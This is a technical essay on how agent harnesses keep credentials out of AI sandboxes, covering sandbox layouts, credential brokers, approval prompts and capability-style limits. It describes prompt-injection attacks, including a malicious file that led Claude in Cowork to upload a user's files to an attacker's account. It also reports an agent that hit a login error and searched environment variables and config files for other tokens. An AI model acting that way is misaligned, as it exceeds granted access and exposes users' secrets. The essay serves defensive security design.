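### Three layouts

Designers can put the harness, its secrets and the model's code in one sandbox, move the harness and its secrets outside it, or move only the secrets outside. The table applies the three questions about each credential to these layouts.

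| Layout | Can the secret enter the context? | Can code run for the model read it? | Can the model have it used without reading it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one sandbox | Yes, if any command prints it | Yes | Yes, for anything the credential allows |
| Harness and secrets outside, code inside | Not from the sandbox, but a user or a tool outside it can still reveal it | No, unless somebody copies it in | Only through the tools the harness offers |
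| Harness and code inside, secrets outside | Not from the sandbox, unless a service returns it in a reply | No, though code may read a session token | Yes, and so can any code in the sandbox, within the proxy's limits |

Putting everything in one sandbox doesn't resolve any of the three questions in the harness's favour. It protects the rest of the machine, but the credentials are still inside the sandbox with the code. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes this arrangement as convenient for prototypes. Storing the credentials in a secrets manager doesn't change the answers if the harness then loads them into the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can read a secret injected this way.

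If the harness and the credentials are outside the sandbox, code inside it can't read the credentials or send its own requests with them. The model can use a credential only indirectly, by making a tool call that the harness can check or refuse.

The layout works only if the sandbox also hides the user's files, which Claude Code's command sandbox mostly doesn't do by default. That sandbox also covers only shell commands, not the harness's own file tools, local MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). A sandbox rule that stops a shell command from reading a key therefore doesn't stop Claude's file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules and would put the key straight into the context.

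One remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine, so that one boundary covers all of its tools. Anthropic recommends this for sessions that run without permission prompts. The credentials then have to be kept outside the boundary, while the harness and code stay inside. Claude Code on the web works this way for GitHub access, where a proxy holds the real token.

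This layout also keeps the model from reading the secrets, but it relies on the proxy to control how they are used. The proxy can't easily distinguish the harness's requests from those of a script running beside it. GitHub says the model proxy in its Agentic Workflows shouldn't count as a barrier against code already in the agent's container. Such code can't copy the token for the model provider, but it may be able to send model requests at the owner's expense. It may also be able to interfere with the harness, for example by changing its settings or reading the saved conversation.

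In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) make a similar criticism of shared sandboxes, arguing that they protect the surroundings from the agent but don't protect the agent from its own code. They prefer to run the harness and the code on separate machines and have a proxy add credentials to the code's outgoing requests. The code can then contact a service during a task without holding the key, and it can't reach the harness. Ubl and Arora work for Vercel, which sells both sandboxes and such a proxy, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

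### Managed Agents: taking the harness out

Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, originally kept everything in one container, including tokens. This let the harness edit files directly, and Anthropic didn't have to design interfaces between separate services.

Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container so that injected instructions and Claude's code couldn't reach the tokens. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and getting text back. For outside services connected through MCP, Anthropic keeps the tokens in a vault that only a separate proxy uses, so the harness doesn't handle them either. The repository token in git's settings may be an exception.

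Reliability was at least as strong a reason for the change. In the old design, if a container failed, the whole session was lost. To investigate a stuck session, an engineer had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data, so in practice Anthropic could hardly debug the service. Now, if a container fails, the harness reports an error to Claude, which can request a new container.

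The new design is also faster. Previously, every session waited for a container to start and clone the repository before the model could begin, even if the task never needed to run code. The harness now starts a container only when Claude calls for one. The time to first token, which is how long a user waits for the model to start responding, fell by about 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile. Sessions that run code still wait for a container, but the wait comes later, when the user can see that work has begun.

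These figures count against the common worry that a stronger boundary must make an agent slower. But they come from one company's service, and much of the gain is due to the many sessions there that don't need a sandbox right away. A coding agent that runs tests in its first step would save less time.

Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026) lists OpenAI, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp alongside Anthropic as companies that released platforms with this layout within a few months. Rivet is a vendor with an interest in the trend, but OpenAI's documentation recommends the same split, with logins, billing, audit logs and human review in the harness and only narrow credentials in the sandbox.

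Moving the harness out of the sandbox makes more work for a smaller team. In *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*, Luzzardi describes that work at Mendral, a startup whose agent serves many engineers in the same company. Ready-made harnesses keep skills and memory files on a local disk. Once the harness runs outside the sandbox, those files must be stored elsewhere, because the sandbox may disappear at any time. Mendral put them in a database and had the harness send each file request to the database or the sandbox, depending on the file's path. Shell commands bypass this routing and can access only the files that are actually in the sandbox. Mendral also had to make sessions that last for hours survive updates to its servers.

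Luzzardi still considers the tradeoff worthwhile, partly because the sandbox contains no credentials to protect. Mendral suspends the sandbox while the model is generating output and can resume it in 25 milliseconds.

### Claude Cowork: one virtual machine, two designs

Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. Anthropic doesn't expect a typical Cowork user to judge whether a shell command is safe, so it wanted a boundary that is always on. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and process list. It gets only two folders from the host: the work folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder.

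In Cowork's first design, the harness's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic saw this as an advantage over Claude Code, in which a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork's first design had no outside process authorized to exempt a command.

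But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It says this had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach.

The argument is convincing for the user's credentials, which stayed in the host's keychain under both designs. The model's code has no more access to them than before. The argument is less convincing for the loop, which reads the same untrusted text as the model. An attacker who exploited a bug in the loop would previously have been confined to the virtual machine, but might now get a foothold on the host. The new design also has a process outside the virtual machine, and Anthropic had considered avoiding one an advantage. The design's safety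 depends on that process never running the model's commands directly on the host.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. There, they were hard to audit, tended to break when the machine was updated, and couldn't work with programs on the host such as databases. They now run on the host like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. This can keep a token in a server's settings out of reach of code in the virtual machine, but a malicious server also runs outside the virtual machine's boundary.

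The virtual machine also made Cowork harder for companies to monitor. Endpoint detection software checks the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack, but Cowork's virtual machine appears as a single process, and the software can't inspect what happens inside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A security team that relies on spotting unusual file access may see less of what an agent does in a virtual machine than if it ran directly on the laptop, even though the isolated agent can do less harm.

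### GitHub's separate containers and shared files

GitHub Agentic Workflows run on GitHub Actions, where any process in a job can normally read the tokens stored in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub therefore splits the job among the containers described earlier, putting the agent in one and the credentials in two others, the tool gateway and the model proxy. The agent's container runs both the harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the commands the model requests, so the harness and code are inside the sandbox and the secrets are outside. The gateway starts each MCP server in its own container, and a firewall container limits the agent's network traffic to approved destinations.

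All the containers run in one virtual machine and share its kernel, which GitHub lists among the components it has to trust. A serious kernel flaw could therefore expose secrets in the neighbouring containers, but the virtual machine would still separate the job from the rest of GitHub's systems.

An agent in an almost empty container would be safe but not very useful. GitHub calls this "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Coding work needs compilers, interpreters, scripts and the state of the repository, which the job's virtual machine already has. Setting them up again in the agent's container would duplicate work, and the firewall would have to allow more download sites, each of which could be used to send data out.

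GitHub mounts the virtual machine's whole file system in the agent's container as read-only, then covers selected paths with empty folders. The agent starts with this view as its entire file system, so it can use the installed tools from their normal locations but can't see the files at the covered paths.

The protection depends on hiding every path that holds a secret, since a forgotten file remains readable. GitHub's *Security Architecture* page differs somewhat from the blog post. It describes a more permissive mode for agents that break in an ordinary container. This mode mounts only some system folders read-only but makes the home directory and the temporary folder writable. Many tools save their logins in the home directory. A build machine created for one job should have far fewer saved logins there than a laptop, but a workflow that logs in to a cloud service before the agent starts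 could leave one.

GitHub deals with the visibility problem by logging activity at each boundary. The firewall logs network destinations, the model proxy logs requests to the model, and the gateway logs tool calls. GitHub also logs access to environment variables inside the agent's container. Investigators can at least use these logs afterwards to see where an agent looked for secrets.

### Why approval prompts don't replace a boundary

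Claude Code originally relied on the user instead of a sandbox. It could read files freely but asked for permission before writing to them, running most commands or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests, up from the 93% cited earlier.

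A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been more careless than they would be with their own keys, but the decline is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

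Many users also reduce the number of approval prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically. For 43% of users, the rules covered general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which can run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Even a careful user can't tell from a request to run the project's tests whether a package loaded by those tests will read the developer's cloud credentials. If the user approves the command, a sandbox still limits what it can reach once it starts. Anthropic explains that the operating system's limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests."

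Sandboxing also reduces the number of permission prompts. They fell by 84% when Anthropic introduced the operating-system sandbox in Claude Code, because commands could run without approval as long as they stayed within the sandbox's limits. That figure measures convenience, not how many secrets the sandbox protected. But with fewer prompts, users are under much less pressure to click through them or turn them off, and they may give more thought to those that remain.

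In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. A second model now judges commands in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the controlled study, which makes it a much better reviewer than the testers were, but it can still miss some. In one incident that Anthropic used to design the reviewer, an agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. The reviewer has to recognize such a search as unauthorized every time. If the credentials are outside the sandbox, the search won't find them, whatever the reviewer decides.

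A permission prompt can also let a command run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may request permission to retry it outside, and an existing rule that approves the command also approves the retry. Users can turn these retries off, but some tools will then fail. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing or if it is running on native Windows, where the sandbox isn't available. Anthropic provides a setting that prevents Claude Code from starting in these cases, and organizations that depend on the sandbox need to turn it on.

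## Credential brokers: adding the secret after the request leaves

If credentials stay outside the sandbox, the code inside still needs a way to use services that require them. A credential broker is a trusted service outside the sandbox that adds the credential to a request after the request has left. The code inside gets a placeholder string that grants no access. Most programs copy a token into the request without checking it and let the service accept or reject it, so a placeholder works as long as the broker replaces it before the request reaches the service.

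The proxy that holds the key in the Codex GitHub Action is a simple broker for one service. Docker, Anthropic and OpenAI now offer brokers that cover many services. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes the same arrangement for agents on Google's Gemini API.

### One request to GitHub

Docker Sandboxes run each coding agent in a microVM on the developer's computer. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists the credential proxy as one of five protections for the host, along with the virtual machine and limits on the network, the shared folders and the container software. Docker gives the agent full control inside the virtual machine, including superuser rights, so the agent could read a secret in any file or process there.

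Suppose the agent in the bug-fix task uses GitHub's command-line tool to open the pull request. According to Docker's *Manage credentials* and the company's other documentation, the request goes through these steps:

1. Before the session, the developer saves a GitHub token in the host's keychain, or tells Docker which program on the host can supply one.
2. In the sandbox, the command-line tool gets a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` instead of the token. It puts the placeholder in the request's authorization header and sends the request to api.github.com over HTTPS.
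3. The request goes to a proxy on the host. Docker routes all of the sandbox's outbound TCP traffic through this proxy, and Docker blocks two other kinds of traffic, UDP and ICMP, completely.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, because otherwise it couldn't read or change the header.
5. The proxy checks the destination. The network policy has to allow the host, and the host has to be one of six that Docker associates with the GitHub token.
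6. The proxy gets the real token from the host and overwrites the header.
7. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection. GitHub receives an ordinary request with a valid token.
8. GitHub's response comes back through the proxy. For some credentials, the proxy first masks any copy of the secret in the response.

The token is never inside the virtual machine, so code that prints every environment variable or searches the whole disk finds only the placeholder. The forced route in step 3 matters more for the network policy, which a program could otherwise avoid, than for the token. A program that found another way out would still have only the placeholder.

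If a program supplies the token, Docker runs it on the host in a fresh temporary folder and tells users to keep the program and its settings out of any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could alter what the host later runs with the user's rights. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker stores secrets in a file protected only by its permissions. The sandbox can't read that file unless the user shares its folder with the sandbox.

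### Tying each secret to its service

The destination check in step 5 enforces origin binding, the rule that a broker attaches a credential only to requests for the service it belongs to. Without this check, code in the sandbox could address a request to any server and the broker would send the token there. Browsers apply a similar rule to cookies, but they record which site set each cookie, while a broker has to rely on a list that somebody wrote.

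| Broker | Destinations that can receive the secret | Where the secret goes |
|---|---|---|
| Docker, built-in services | A fixed list for each service | The authentication header |
| Docker, custom secrets | Hosts the user lists, with wildcards allowed | Only the headers set for that secret |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Hosts the user lists; some users can add wildcards | A header, for ordinary API keys |
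| Managed Agents vault | Listed hosts, or any host if the developer chooses | Headers, the body or both |
| OpenAI vault | Exact host names only | A header |

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* strongly recommends limiting a key to a list of hosts in Managed Agents, but it also describes an unrestricted setting for developers who can't name every destination in advance. That setting removes origin binding, so any server the sandbox can reach could receive the key.

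By default, the vault in Managed Agents replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body of a request. Anthropic calls replacing them only in headers the narrower choice, because agents often build the body from the content they are working on. If a placeholder ended up in a document that an agent uploaded to an approved host, the host would receive the document with the real key in it.

OpenAI keeps one list of hosts the sandbox can connect to and another of hosts for which the proxy can supply the secret. A sandbox can therefore download from a site without sending it a credential. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, listing a host for a secret also lets the session connect to that host, even if the network setting would block it. Anthropic excludes some hosts from this feature, including the main public package registries, which don't need a user's API key.

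Packages called kits configure Docker's sandboxes and can declare which credentials they need and where to send them. A malicious kit could name its author's server as the destination, so Docker asks the user to approve the credentials and domains for any kit that doesn't come with the product. If nobody is there to answer, the sandbox starts without the credential.

The brokers also differ in how quickly a replacement key takes effect, which matters after a suspected leak. Docker's service secrets and Anthropic's vault pass the new key to running sandboxes. With OpenAI's vault, a new environment credential takes effect only in a new session, and deleting the stored credential doesn't stop a session already running. In each case the developer still has to revoke the old key at the service that issued it.

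A proxy can control requests without being a broker. In an NVIDIA tutorial, the user pastes a GitHub token into the conversation with Claude Code, which then tries to push code. The proxy blocks the push because the sandbox's default policy allows only reading from GitHub, but the model has already received the token.

### Letting a tool make the call

A harness can also give the model a tool that makes the authenticated request for it. To open a pull request, for example, the model supplies details such as the title, and a service outside the sandbox contacts GitHub. Anthropic points out that this avoids the need to intercept encrypted traffic, because the service that holds the credential also creates the request.

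OpenClaw has a tool of this kind for sessions that run on another machine. The agent's request to publish its work carries no credentials and no authority over a repository. Once OpenClaw's gateway has accepted the finished files, it commits any remaining changes, pushes the branch and opens a draft pull request. The gateway takes the repository and branches from its own record of the session, so an injected instruction can't redirect the push by naming another repository.

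Managed Agents handles MCP tools similarly. Their calls go through the separate proxy, which has access to the vault. The proxy uses a token for the session to find the credential. The vault stores each credential under the address of one MCP server. If no credential matches the address, the proxy tries to connect without one.

A custom tool can check what a request means more easily than a general broker can. A pull-request tool, for example, receives the repository and branch as separate values and can compare both with what the session is supposed to change. A custom tool can also use any form of authentication, since it doesn't need a placeholder to reach the broker intact. But somebody has to write a tool for every operation, and existing programs can't use it. If a project's tests call GitHub directly, they can't use a pull-request tool, but they will work unchanged with a broker. It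 therefore makes sense to use tools for a few important writes and a broker for the many ordinary requests a build makes.

### A proxy that understands Git

The GitHub proxy in Claude Code on the web combines features of both. Git works normally in the virtual machine, but the proxy checks each operation before adding the real token.

In October 2025, Anthropic said the proxy allowed pushes only to the configured branch. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still said that a push worked only on the session's current branch. By November, Anthropic had replaced this with a weaker rule. The proxy now stops the agent from deleting branches and from pushing tags or anything else that isn't a branch, but it "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Anyone who wants that limit has to set it on GitHub with branch protection rules.

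The token is as well hidden as before, but the agent can do more with it. If a project has no branch protection and the user can push to the main branch, the proxy no longer stops the agent from pushing there too. A developer who relied on the 2025 description would have lost a safeguard without changing any settings.

The proxy also allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It blocks GitHub's GraphQL API completely. GraphQL requests all go to the same address and describe the operation in the body, so they are harder to check than requests whose address names the repository. As a result, common commands for pull requests and issues fail in GitHub's command-line tool, and Claude has to use the older REST API instead.

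If a user sets a GitHub token as an ordinary environment variable, the sandbox gets the real value, and any code in the session can read it. The proxy still blocks GraphQL requests that use that token.

### Where Managed Agents keeps its Git token

Anthropic's engineering post left open whether Managed Agents stores the repository's token in a settings file that code in the sandbox could read. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* says the service uses the token to clone and push, never returns it through the API, and lets the developer replace it while a session is running. It doesn't say where the token is stored. *Managed Agents*, a reference guide that appears to be a copy of Anthropic's own, says that the token never enters the container and that a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after the request has left the sandbox.

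If the guide is accurate, Managed Agents handles Git much as Claude Code on the web does, and code in the sandbox can't read the token. This is probably true, because it fits Anthropic's stated aim of keeping tokens out of the sandbox. But the guide is a second-hand copy, and a developer with a valuable repository shouldn't rely on it alone. Anthropic advises giving the token only the permissions it needs, which limits the damage whether or not code in the sandbox can read it.

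### When the service sends the secret back

A broker adds the secret only after the request leaves the sandbox, but the service may send it back in the reply. For example, an error message might repeat the failed request's headers, and the harness would then put the secret into the model's context.

Docker lets users set up custom secrets for services outside its built-in list. When Docker's proxy has inserted one of these into a request, it searches the headers and body of the response for the secret and masks any match. It recognises the original value and three common encodings. If the response is partial or uses an unsupported encoding, the proxy can't search it properly and returns an error instead.

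Docker says this filtering can't guarantee that a secret stays hidden. The proxy doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way connections, and it can miss a secret that the service has split across several fields. Masking can also make a response unreadable to the program that requested it. Custom secrets must have at least eight characters, which helps keep the filter from masking harmless text.

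The filter doesn't cover the GitHub token in the example, because GitHub is a built-in service. It covers a token for GitHub's npm package registry, which needs a custom secret because it isn't one of the six built-in hosts. A well-run service has little reason to repeat a token, so the gap may seldom matter for GitHub, but it matters more for internal services with detailed error pages.

Filtering for a known secret also can't help when the service issues a new one. Some programs send a long-lived secret to a login server and get back a temporary token. Anthropic warns that its vault replaces values only in outgoing requests, so the temporary token reaches the sandbox in plain text. It recommends that the developer make the exchange elsewhere and store the token in the vault. Docker can handle some logins on the host, but if a kit opts out of masking, the response containing the real token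 enters the sandbox.

### Requests a broker can't complete

Replacing a header works only if the client sends the secret exactly as it received it. Some clients check at start-up that a key has the right format and reject an obvious placeholder. A developer can often solve this by using a more realistic placeholder, which is why Docker's custom secrets let developers choose their own.

Requests that must be signed are harder for a broker to handle. Amazon's cloud services, for example, normally expect the client to sign each request with its secret key. A client that has only a placeholder calculates the wrong signature, and the broker can't correct it by replacing text. OpenAI recommends keeping such a key in the application and offering the model a tool that performs the operation requiring it.

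Other services expect the key in the web address or request body, where some brokers don't look for it. Database connections usually don't use HTTP. Docker's proxy can forward other kinds of TCP traffic, but that traffic has no HTTP header to rewrite, so the database password has to be handled another way.

For SSH, Docker instead forwards the user's ssh-agent into the sandbox by default, although newer kits have to request it. This is convenient for git and keeps the keys on the host, but code in the sandbox could also use ssh-agent's signatures to log in to any server the network policy allows that accepts those keys.

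Programs also have to send their traffic to the proxy. Anthropic says most common tools use the standard environment variables that name a proxy, but some connect directly. The `fetch` function in Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript, ignores the variables by default. If the sandbox has no direct route out, such a program fails. The sandbox's designer can fix this by redirecting all outgoing traffic to the proxy at the network level, which requires no changes to the program.

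Redirected traffic is still encrypted. HTTPS is designed partly to prevent anyone between a program and a website from reading or changing their traffic, and a broker has to do both. When a program connects to GitHub, the proxy therefore presents its own certificate for GitHub's address. The program would normally reject this certificate, so the sandbox's designer adds the certificate authority that issued it to the list of authorities the sandbox trusts.

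From then on, the proxy can impersonate any website to programs in the sandbox and read everything they send and receive, including private data unrelated to the credential. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could also impersonate websites to programs there, so the key must stay outside the sandbox. Only the sandbox should trust the certificate, since the user's own browser doesn't need to. Programs that keep their own list of trusted issuers need separate configuration, and some may not work.

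Calls to the model provider can avoid the interception. In Claude Code, a developer can set the address of the model service to that of the proxy. The harness then sends its requests to the proxy unencrypted, and the proxy adds the key and makes the encrypted connection to the provider.

### The sandbox's own key

A broker shouldn't serve everyone who can reach it, so it needs a way to recognise its own sandboxes. Hosted services often use another credential for this, and that credential has to be inside the sandbox.

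Code written by the agent can read the environment key that connects a developer's sandbox to OpenAI's agent service. The application's main key is far more valuable, since it can be used to start sessions, pay for model calls and, if the developer allows it, manage the vault. In the setup OpenAI describes, an external proxy adds the credentials for approved destinations, and only the environment key remains readable in the sandbox.

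Claude Code's session credential for Git has a similar role. It replaces a GitHub token but works only through the broker, Anthropic's proxy, so a thief who used it would face the same checks as before.

This is an improvement, but the sandbox's own key is still a narrowly scoped token, and Anthropic had decided against relying on such tokens in Managed Agents. The key's safety depends on how strict the broker's rules are and whether the key works outside the sandbox. A careful design would make the key expire with the session, accept it only from the sandbox's network address, and let the developer revoke it without replacing the real credentials behind the broker.

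A broker on the same machine as the caller may not need the caller to prove its identity with a key, which someone could copy. The broker can instead query the operating system to identify the process at the other end of a local connection.

### Sixteen tests of a vault

Product documentation describing brokers has been easier to find than published tests of them. Kenney and colleagues tested one broker, Corvic Security Vault, in a September 2026 study. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they ran the tests in their own account.

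The vault stores each credential with the address of its service in a record called a connector. Code written by the agent gets only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to that address, the platform adds the credential as a header. Kenney and colleagues wanted to check, from inside the sandbox, that code couldn't see the credential, that the vault sent it only to the right address, and that the sandbox had no cloud identity that code could use in place of the credential.

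They ran two experiments on 27 September, each with one connector, and wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand. The first used a connector for FRED, an economic data service. Its probes searched the environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files, and tried two internal addresses where cloud machines can often obtain credentials. The second used a GitHub connector and examined the headers that the code had prepared before its request left the sandbox.

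As negative controls, the code in both experiments sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, and to unrelated services that require a login. If the vault had attached the credential to every request, the echo services would have revealed it. The positive control was an authenticated call to GitHub, which had to succeed. Without it, a sandbox with no network connection could have passed the other tests.

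All 16 probes met their security expectations. The call to GitHub succeeded even though the code supplied no credential. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of the 12 credential files existed. The echo services returned no authorization header, OpenAI's service rejected a request as unauthenticated, and both internal cloud addresses timed out.

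The FRED connector didn't work because it was set up to send the key as a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. FRED replied that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately, as a functional failure that disclosed nothing. The failure also slightly weakens the first experiment, because no successful call showed that the vault was using the FRED key. The evidence for origin binding is stronger for GitHub, where the authenticated call worked and the echo services still received nothing.

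Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. They multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into the prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector has too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
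| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or errors leak a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Someone misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The authors assume, for instance, that users will stop pasting secrets once a connector is available. The order of the remaining risks is still plausible. Excess privileges and prompt injection score highest once a vault is in place, because it doesn't reduce what a token allows or stop an attacker from influencing the model's choices.

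Kenney and colleagues didn't test whether a credential could follow a redirect to another site, what happens when a host name starts pointing to a different machine, or whether an attacker who took over an approved service could capture the credential. They also didn't test login token renewal, MCP sessions or browser tools. They ran no repeated trials, and their search for known token formats could have missed an unfamiliar one. The vault's encryption, audit logs and separation between customers also remain unverified.

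The vault's basic mechanism worked for one GitHub connector on one day, but the results don't show how well it would resist an attacker. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault.

### CapSeal: approving the whole request

The brokers described so far mostly decide by destination, so the agent can usually choose the operation and content of any request to an approved host. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that also checks the operation and content. The agent asks the broker for permission to do something specific, and the broker then does it, so the agent never sends an authenticated request itself.

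The agent opens a session with the broker over a local connection, and the operating system identifies the calling process. The agent then names the secret and describes the request, including its method (such as reading or posting), host, path and expected body structure. A policy allows the request, refuses it or requires further approval. If the policy allows it, the agent gets a handle, a reference that works only in that session. A handle can expire or be limited to a set number of uses, and the broker rejects copies of earlier messages.

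When the agent uses the handle, the broker compares the actual request with the approved description. It checks the size and headers, refuses any authorization header the agent supplies, and validates the body before using the credential. It also removes credentials from the response and records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

CapSeal handles SSH more strictly than Docker does. Jin and colleagues chose not to forward ssh-agent because they consider the restrictions on a forwarded connection hard to enforce, so their broker runs the remote command itself. It limits the command, its arguments and the length of the output, and it checks the server's identity against a saved key.

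Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two setups in which the agent held the secret directly. Over both HTTP and SSH, they used fixed prompts for an ordinary task, an attempt to extract the secret, and an attempt to use it outside its permitted scope.

| Result | Direct access, both setups | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key leaked | 0% | 0% |
| Credential used outside its scope, HTTP and SSH | 0% | 0% |
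| Ordinary tasks completed, HTTP and SSH | 100% | 100% |

The first row supports the basic case for any broker, since an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have. The third row provides little evidence about CapSeal's main addition, its detailed checks, because the agents with direct access never misused their credentials in these tests and the checks had nothing to prevent. A better test would use attacks that succeed against an ordinary header-replacing proxy, but Jin and colleagues didn't include such a proxy in their security comparison.

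The speed results are more useful. In 500 measured trials for each protocol, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. The services were on the same machine, and the SSH figure excludes the time to connect and log in. Even so, the delay from the checks would be hard to notice next to the time taken by an internet request or a model's response. CapSeal was also faster than simplified versions of two other enforcement systems, which Jin and colleagues had rebuilt from public descriptions.

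Unlike a proxy that only replaces a header, CapSeal can allow an agent to post to one path on a service, limit how often it does so, and refuse every other operation there. But somebody has to write a policy and a description of the body for each kind of request. The agent also has to use CapSeal's tools, so ordinary programs that contact a service directly don't benefit. Because the agent proposes the scope of its own permission, a lax policy could give it access almost as broad as the original token's.

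CapSeal also depends on the broker being isolated from other processes. Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system keeps local processes apart and that the attacker doesn't have superuser rights. The first assumption may be false on a laptop where the agent's commands run without a sandbox under the same account as the broker.

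## Using a secret without learning it

Hiding a key doesn't limit what it can be used for. A broker that keeps a GitHub token out of the sandbox will still add it to a request to delete a branch, and GitHub will delete the branch if the token permits it. That is why excess privileges and prompt injection remained the largest risks in the vault ratings by Kenney and colleagues.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

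The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

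The obvious repairs didn't work. If the compiler refused to write to any file in the system directory, it would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added another. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources.

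Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. Under this scheme, the user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file cannot pass a capability for it.

A credential broker is in much the same position as the compiler. Its authority comes from the token's owner, but the requests come from a sandbox where a stranger's README may have influenced the model. If an injected instruction makes a coding agent try to copy part of a private file into a public issue, the broker confirms that the request is for GitHub and adds the token. GitHub then accepts the request, so the stranger has used the user's authority even though each component followed its rules.

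OpenClaw's publishing tool comes close to Hardy's remedy, because the agent can't choose the repository or branch. But the Tymshare user had no right to the billing file, whereas a coding agent normally has the right to change the repository it is working on. An attacker can inject an instruction to make a harmful change to that same repository.

### An approved address and a stranger's account

Anthropic learned of a related gap in Claude Cowork from an outside report. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only addresses on an egress allowlist, which included Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it. A malicious file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination,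 which was on the list.

The sandbox worked as designed, and the attack didn't involve the user's credentials. Origin binding restricts where the user's secrets can go, so it would not have stopped a request that carried someone else's key.

Anthropic now considers each allowlist entry a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function it offers. It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing its own API had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. The same reasoning applies to a code host or file-storage service where anyone can open an account.

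To close the gap, Anthropic put a proxy inside the virtual machine to check traffic to the API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other API client. But this means code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

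Brokers that overwrite the authorization header, such as the proxy in the Codex GitHub Action, should have a similar effect for the services whose keys they hold. For every other address on an allowlist, someone still has to work out what a stranger with an account there could receive.

### Limiting what a credential can do

The most dependable limit is the credential's scope, meaning the resources and operations that the service accepts it for. The service enforces the scope, so it applies even if the broker fails or someone steals the token. But a harness can't make the scope narrower than the service allows. If a service has only one permission for all write operations, an agent that needs to post comments may also be able to delete files.

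Giving a secret a short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works, as with the cookies in Google's device-bound sessions. It does little against misuse while the agent is still running.

A broker can check the method and path of each web request to enforce limits that the service lacks. The method indicates the kind of operation, such as GET for reading or DELETE for removing, and the path identifies the resource. A rule might allow GET requests anywhere in one repository but POST requests only to its list of pull requests. CapSeal can enforce rules like this. Such rules are less useful when a service puts the operation in the body of the request, as GitHub's GraphQL API does. A rule that permits only reading also doesn't stop data from getting out, because a GET request can carry data in its address.

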